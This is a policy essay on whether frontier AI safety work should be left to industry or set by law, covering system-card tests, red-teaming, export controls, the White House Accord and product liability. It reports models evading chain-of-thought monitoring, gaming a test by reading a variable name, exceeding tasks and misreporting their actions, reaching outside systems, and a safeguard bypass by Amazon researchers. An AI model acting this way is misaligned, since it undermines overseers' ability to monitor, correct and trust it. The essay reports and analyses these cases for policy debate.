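# Does safety work on AI products need regulation, or can the industry govern itself?

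## What safety work AI companies do now, and what the law requires of them

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text, images and code, and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, build the most capable current models, which the industry calls frontier models. Laws that single out frontier models usually define them by training computation, cost or the developer's revenue.

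AI companies do routine safety work as part of making and selling their products. They test their models, train them to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and write up the results. Until 2025, companies in Europe and the United States did nearly all of this by choice. The European Union and several American states have since made parts of it compulsory for the largest developers, and the rest is still voluntary. Many people who agree that the work is worth doing disagree about whether the law should require it, and much of their disagreement depends on what the work consists of and whom it protects.

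### From training to sale

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the example here because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the fullest recent account of a company's safety work. A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. Outside organisations ran some of the tests on Astra, but OpenAI wrote the card.

Safety work begins in training. OpenAI trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants, following a document called the Model Spec. The model learns to refuse help with weapons, to ask before it spends a user's money, and to observe stricter limits with users under 18. It also learns to resist malicious instructions written by an automated attacker named GPT-Red. OpenAI then tested the model, Astra, on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help.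 On those involving the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so Astra's result was not simply due to training against the same attackers.

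Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm so that the company can find and fix the faults. OpenAI ran an automated search of Astra for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. One part of that search took an estimated 200,000 processor-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. Four private firms also attacked Astra. Unlike ordinary customers, they could see which filter had blocked them, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Given 15 attempts at a scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent against Astra, down from 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

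Red-teamers look for ways around a model's safeguards, and tests for dangerous capabilities measure what the model could do if those safeguards failed. A company decides in advance which dangerous capabilities to test for and what it will do if a model has them, and publishes these decisions in a frontier safety framework. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which has levels named High and Critical. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. How faithfully companies follow their frameworks is a separate question, but the frameworks are central to this safety work, and most of the new laws build on them.

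In a cybersecurity test of Astra, for example, OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, then supervised without offering hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue against the Critical label, but it did not.

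The biology tests depend more on judgement. Astra scored 55.78 per cent on questions about faults in virology experiments, while OpenAI puts a strong expert's score at about 31 per cent. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level and none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI chose the pass marks for three of the four Critical tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting a pass mark is difficult. It also retired an older test, in part because some interim versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

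OpenAI's staff then wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership approved the model for sale. No American law required the company to get approval from anyone outside it.

The safeguards around the model include input and output filters. A fast classifier checks whether each message concerns biology or cybersecurity and passes any that do to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it crosses the threshold. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause an answer halfway. Vetted security professionals get looser settings, under which Astra completed 92 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept attack, compared with 2.4 per cent under the standard settings. Anthropic similarly releases one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026)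 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

Someone who stole a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, could run the model without any filters if they had enough computers. To guard against theft, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, limits who can access them, restricts outgoing network traffic and runs a programme against insider threats.

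OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with businesses so that they could repair their own weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). After release, an automated system monitors the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be doing something the user did not ask for. The system runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and OpenAI does not apply it to one of its developer interfaces. The company also watches for customers who keep probing forbidden subjects, and can restrict or ban their accounts.

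The last kind of safety work is fixing flaws and responding to incidents. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw. An incident response plan sets out who is alerted when something goes wrong, who can shut a system down and whom the company tells. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 outline of safety work, has a section on incident response. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system's most urgent alerts page the security team. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then tightened these internal controls and paused any work on Astra that did not yet comply with them.

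Companies do publish unwelcome results. Monitors rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at shaping that text on request, succeeding 60.9 per cent of the time at one range of lengths, against 16.1 per cent for Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI found the successor model better still at evading such monitoring in some tests. The public knows about these results because OpenAI chose to measure and publish them. Gray Swan and Irregular tested the model, whereas an external auditor checks whether a company's safety controls exist and work.

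### Who bears the harm when a company skips the work

Whether a company has a reason of its own to do each piece of this work depends on who gets hurt without it.

Accuracy, resistance to prompt injection and asking before acting mostly protect the customer. In workplace tests OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 38.0 per cent rate of unauthorised transactions and Astra 6.8 per cent. With the standard instruction to seek approval, the rates were 7.4 and 4.3 per cent. A business that loses money to a careless agent will notice and can switch suppliers, so the seller has a commercial reason to improve. That reason is weaker when the user is a child or a person in distress, who may not recognise the harm and may not be the one paying. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem by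 changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, and left a more fundamental fix to the training of later models.

Other work protects third parties who could be identified afterwards, such as the target of a fraud, someone whose former partner tracks their movements, or a firm whose server an agent breaks into. This work includes training models to refuse requests for help with such acts, banning accounts, and containing agents during tests. Economists call harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller a negative externality, and they expect a market to produce too much of it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the finished product's additional safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious requests least often.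 Customers pay for the helpfulness, but the missing refusals would hurt other people. Anthropic adds safeguards before sale, at its own expense.

Some safety work mainly protects the public at large, including capability tests in biology and cybersecurity, the filters based on those tests, and security for the model weights. OpenAI's worst cases include an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. A customer could use the product for years without noticing that this work had stopped. The damage from a disaster might exceed what the company could pay.

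Protecting the public also inconveniences some customers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's filters on requests it had already sorted into dangerous and harmless. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the dangerous ones, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 99 per cent, so more scientists with ordinary questions now get turned away. Anthropic made a similar choice with Opus 5.5, temporarily giving its cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin although they were stopping too many innocent requests. Both companies accepted this inconvenience to customers even though no law set the margin. It is much harder to know whether they would keep accepting it while a rival sold a less restrictive model.

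Some safety work protects both the public and the company or its customers. Securing model weights protects the public from thieves and protects the company's most valuable property, so a company would do some of it anyway. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files can also stop it from attacking a stranger's server.

The case for regulation depends partly on whom the safety work protects. The market already rewards work that protects customers, so a statute may add little beyond paperwork. Third parties can sue, but they have to trace the harm to the model and prove it. Neither the market nor the courts are well suited to preventing a rare catastrophe, because customers do not foresee it and lawsuits come afterwards. Much of the argument is therefore about what share of safety work is meant to prevent such catastrophes, and whether reputation, staff pressure and fear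 of a disaster give companies enough reason to do it.

### Four degrees of legal force

Of the ways society can ask for safety work, self-governance has the least force behind it. A company or an industry sets, applies and checks its own safety rules, and faces no legal penalty for breaking them. Self-governance often takes the form of voluntary commitments, which are public promises, frequently made to a government, that no law directly enforces. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are an example. Twenty AI companies have signed them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules and proposals.

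Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens, and injured people enforce it through lawsuits. If an AI agent sends a customer's money to a stranger, the customer can sue the seller under ordinary contract or product law. The customer can do this without an AI statute, but may not win.

Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body or a private verifier sets the rules or checks that companies follow them, while a government approves and oversees the arrangement. In the United States, for example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

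A binding rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs and is backed by penalties or the power to stop a release. For example, New York's new law will require frontier developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whether or not anyone sues.

### The law in December 2026

| Place | What the law asks of frontier developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
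| California | S.B. 53: publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act: publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | S.B. 315: similar duties, plus mandatory third-party evaluation | Approved by June 2026 |
| US federal law | No statute on frontier safety | Government tests before release are voluntary |
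| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier models | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement |
| China | Rules on generative AI: security assessment and registration for many services open to the public | In force since August 2023 |

The American state laws and the European rules are similar because both resemble what the companies were already doing. CSIS found four duties in every text it compared: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. More demanding proposals have had less success. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. The California and New York bills both lost their requirements for outside evaluation before they were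 signed, and California now only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

The new laws have changed the consequences of breaking a safety framework more than what the framework contains. Companies once followed their frameworks because they had promised to. California now requires them to publish and follow these frameworks, though they still choose most of the tests and pass marks. The state laws also focus on harm to the public at large, in line with the sorting above, because they set a high bar for catastrophe, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Customers and individual victims must rely on other laws. The European rules also cover violations of rights and damage to the environment.

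Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, raises the question of pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A sponsor is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

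The federal government carries out pre-release review, in which a government or outside evaluator examines a model before the company offers it to users. CSIS lists agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider, voluntary scheme for early access. Even without a safety statute, the government can restrict access to models, and in the same month it used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models.

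### The four positions

Some people think companies will keep doing this work without a law, because customers, investors and staff expect it and because good practice changes faster than any statute. Others think harm needs a legal remedy but that ordinary product law already supplies one, through courts and consumer-protection agencies that hold sellers responsible for dangerous goods. Advocates of binding rules want companies to have legal duties before harm occurs, at least for frontier models, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. They have some support inside the industry. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill of this sort, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Defenders of supervised self-regulation would let industry bodies or private verifiers write and check the technical rules, because they have the expertise. They would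 also have a government approve and oversee this work, because an industry left alone is apt to go easy on itself.

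## The case that companies will do this work without a law

People who expect companies to do safety work without a law argue first that customers can take their business away from a company that sells a carelessly made product. President Trump's administration generally takes this view, although it has made one large exception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defends much of it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has praised the voluntary agreement that the White House reached with AI companies in September 2026.

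Much safety training also makes a model more useful. Without it, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Companies train it to follow instructions, to ask before it does something risky and to report honestly what it has done. Customers want these behaviors, and so do people who worry about AI agents exceeding their instructions.

AI companies also have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and a rule prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete, as National Law Review points out in an analysis of the September agreement. If a statute had named the flawed biology test that OpenAI retired during its work on Astra, for example, the company would have had to keep running it until legislators amended the law. ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), a statement on the promises that seven companies had just made to the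 White House, likewise argues that promises are quicker to write and revise than laws.

This is a good reason not to put tests and pass marks into a statute. It is a much weaker argument against a law that requires a company to have effective controls and let outsiders check them. According to National Law Review, such a requirement may stay relevant considerably longer.

Opponents of regulation also fear the harm a mistaken rule could do. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the administration's 2025 strategy as an effort to keep government from slowing AI down and to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China. CSIS finds the same aim in a December 2025 executive order. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at Cato, argued in the Washington Examiner that rigid rules could stifle the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. He also warned that a government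 that tightens the rules for today's models will probably tighten them further when stronger ones arrive.

American rules do not bind Chinese developers. In June 2026 China was getting closer to a rival for Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Chinese companies were also releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. A rule that slowed only American companies could make them lose their lead without removing the danger. How much they would lose depends on the rule. Keeping a model off the market for a year could be ruinous, while publishing a safety framework the company has already written would do far less damage.

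### What buyers and investors reward

There is little direct evidence that buyers reward safety or that incidents reduce a company's revenue or market value. The commercial argument rests mostly on reasoning about what a sensible customer would do, and some of what companies report points the other way. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers" and said that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. These customers were objecting to an inconvenience that mostly protected other people.

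Investors have not obviously punished OpenAI for its safety problems. In the months before November 2026, the company disclosed that its models had reached outside systems during tests, and it briefly paused training of its most capable models. It was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027, but Bloomberg does not connect the delay with the incidents. Investors may trust OpenAI to fix these problems, or they may be paying for capability and care little about the problems.

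### Models that companies held back

Companies' decisions not to release a model are better evidence. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without checking back and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. It calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

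Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "laziness", OpenAI's term for slacking off when a task becomes difficult. Customers would have liked that persistence, but OpenAI had to weigh it against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that there is a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment, meaning how far a model acts as people intend. This complicates the claim that safety training makes a model more useful, since persistence is useful too.

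The decision had a downside for OpenAI, but probably a small one. According to its *Research* page, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it describes as having near-Astra intelligence, the day after the announcement. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. OpenAI released the next Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, so customers waited about seven weeks longer than they might have for an improved flagship.

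Paying customers would also have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision to withhold it fits the commercial argument well. It is weaker evidence that companies will address dangers to everyone else. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model to be rated High in its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for disobedience, but it responded to GPT-6.2 Astra's dangerous capabilities by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters, and then released the model. Both decisions may have been right, but OpenAI made them under standards it had written itself.

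Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to explain by customers' wishes. In April 2026 the model's cybersecurity skills drew attention from Wall Street and government officials. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally and gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. The company gave up general sales of a model that many people wanted, and this benefited anyone whose software had flaws, whether or not they were its customers.

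Anthropic took a similar approach in June, when it first offered a model of this class to the public. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It limited Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

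Companies do not always choose such limits freely. In late June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, and Axios reports that this followed a government request. By then the administration had set up a voluntary scheme for examining new models and had forced one model off the market.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as the source of the first federal review framework for frontier models. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier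 models".

A developer can ask the government whether a model in development falls into this class. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack before the public gets access.

None of this is compulsory, and Trump wrote into the order that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The benchmark covers only cybersecurity, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

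Parts of the industry objected even to this. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, called the May draft about as mild as a serious government response could be. Its author was more troubled by the administration's lack of a reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI.

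The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House did not publish it. Only participating companies could see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. The Cato Institute was also unhappy, although it favours light regulation. Londoño (2026) objected to the unpublished rules in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, and in Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* he complains that the White House seems not to have asked what the framework is meant to achieve. Companies outside the group cannot easily prepare for a review when they cannot see its details, and the public cannot tell which tests a model has passed.

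### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The administration's conduct shows that this arrangement was not entirely voluntary. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter telling the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone.

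Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the discovery was. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Sacks's account, in which the export order was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product before safety. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

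Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic reports that every model it tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but its tests are specific, and the government's letter contained no comparable detail.

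The legal tool was an "is informed" letter. Under the export control regulations, the Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

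The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule on military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the department restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

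A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, but a Fable user gets answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. It could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, although Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he too thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

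The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic publicly promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside the government's testers, and provide computing power for the testers' research.

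Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Trump had declared that his order authorised no mandatory licensing. The order still authorised none, but the Commerce Department had found a licensing power elsewhere, and the department decided when Anthropic had done enough. Any American developer that now receives a government request has to consider what may happen if it refuses.

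Opponents of regulation can cite the episode as an example of the damaging official mistakes they warn about. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the order as a bad idea applied badly. Supporters of legislation can reply that a statute would have set a standard of proof and a procedure, both of which Anthropic lacked in June. Rozenshtein wants Congress to provide them. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

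The episode also makes later good behaviour harder to interpret. A company that opened its models to government testers after June may have wanted to reassure customers or to avoid receiving a similar letter.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed to four layers of control. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for putting the controls in place, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

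| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from getting into other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
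| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems | "Aim to" hold a review by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Trump praised their "self-policing" and called the agreement morally binding. In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg said the agreement should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended.

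The design has merit. Banks and public companies rely on a similar sequence of management controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. A board committee that hears directly from auditors is also harder for an executive to ignore when a release is due and the tests have gone badly. In Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) also calls the framework a positive step in many ways, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

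The Accord has no legal force, however. According to National Law Review, it carries no penalties, no federal agency supervises compliance, and the companies need not publish their audits. The text sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence, so each company can choose and pay its own. It also does not require the board committee to take any particular action when an auditor finds a serious fault. A company could receive a damning report and carry on, and customers would not know unless someone told them. This is a problem for the commercial argument in particular, because customers cannot choose the safer company if they cannot tell which one it is.

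The December dates give outsiders something to check, but the companies have to hire auditors a month before minimum standards for the controls are due. At first, the auditors may be checking each company against whatever that company has decided to do.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but said they would carry them out whether or not anyone required them to. The government is still working out its policy. A new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials has 120 days from its creation in early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

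In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses, distinguishes between government review of AI models and industry self-regulation. The June order provides government review. The Accord comes closer to self-regulation, but it does not yet have an industry body that can discipline members.

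### Harm to people who are not customers

The obvious weakness in the commercial argument is that customers have little reason to pay for work that protects strangers. Its defenders can reply that the same fault often harms both customers and strangers. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes tried to use outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, which could have harmed the user and the owners of the outside systems. By holding the model back, OpenAI protected both. This reply applies to many faults in agents that act on a person's behalf.

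Some of the potential victims also have commercial power over the developer. Amazon, which has large computer systems to defend, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found the weakness in Fable 5. Since then, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have begun drafting a common scale with Anthropic for judging how serious a jailbreak is. As Anthropic describes the proposal, a jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a weapon, and was easy to find. For the worst class, Anthropic says it would start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. No law required this work, and the partners have good business reasons to do it, but Anthropic announced it on the day the government lifted the export controls.

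A company may also protect strangers because it fears how the public and the government would react to a disaster. This incentive is real, but it would shrink if the government promised never to legislate and never to send another letter like the one of 12 June. People who cite it as a reason to leave companies alone are therefore relying partly on the threat of a law.

These pressures are weakest for rare catastrophes outside cybersecurity. No business partner has as immediate a stake in preventing an engineered disease as Amazon has in preventing cyberattacks, and the June order's benchmark does not test for biological risks. OpenAI and Anthropic filter biology questions anyway, which counts in favour of self-governance. But both have staked their reputations on safety, so their example is a poor guide to what a struggling competitor would do. Anthropic itself wants the rules that emerge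 from its work with the government to become "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer.

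## The case that ordinary product law is enough

Companies that sell AI models already have to obey laws that long predate chatbots. Product liability law makes a seller pay when a defective product injures someone, and negligence law makes a company pay for damage caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Consumer-protection agencies can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and specialised regulators oversee medicines, cars, aircraft and banks. People who think these laws are enough accept that customers alone will not keep every company careful, but they doubt that a statute aimed at AI models would add much.

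Laws that predate modern AI can still apply to its misuse. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a political consultant who used AI to clone President Biden's voice for calls discouraging people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on recorded calls, and fined the company that carried the calls $1 million for failing to verify caller IDs properly. Neither fine required a law specific to AI. Wildeford adds that enforcing such laws and containing the damage are harder, and he expects the most dangerous systems to need stronger measures.

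Negligence law can also give voluntary safety work some legal force. When a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test their agents for prompt injection, a developer that skips the test will have trouble defending itself after an attack. A company that follows its industry's standard can still be found negligent if that standard is too low. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable because their boats had no working radios, although few of their competitors' boats carried them.

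### Rules for uses rather than models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for regulating what people do with AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but they call it "normal" because they think society can handle it much as it has handled other powerful technologies, such as electricity and the internet. The core of their argument, as they put it in a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so companies, regulators and users can step in at many points.

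Narayanan and Kapoor's example of misuse is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get someone's password. The criminal might use a model to collect public information about an employee and then write a persuasive message. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. They therefore place the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

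They also thought that training a model to refuse misuse was inherently brittle. That claim is less convincing than it was in early 2025, given how well Astra resisted OpenAI's biological jailbreaks. But better refusals do not solve the phishing problem, because each request still looks innocent.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk industries face heavy regulation whether or not they use AI. Self-driving cars are their main success story. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a reputation for being lax. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was partly responsible for these results, but they also give regulators some credit, because the threat of losing a licence restrained every company. This considerably qualifies the case for ordinary product law, since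 a regulator that can take cars off the road has much more power than a court that awards damages after a crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When a car causes a crash, people can usually see that it was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed a teenager, and the question is still in dispute after years of research. Market forces did not make social media companies careful enough, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI products to resemble cars and others social media.

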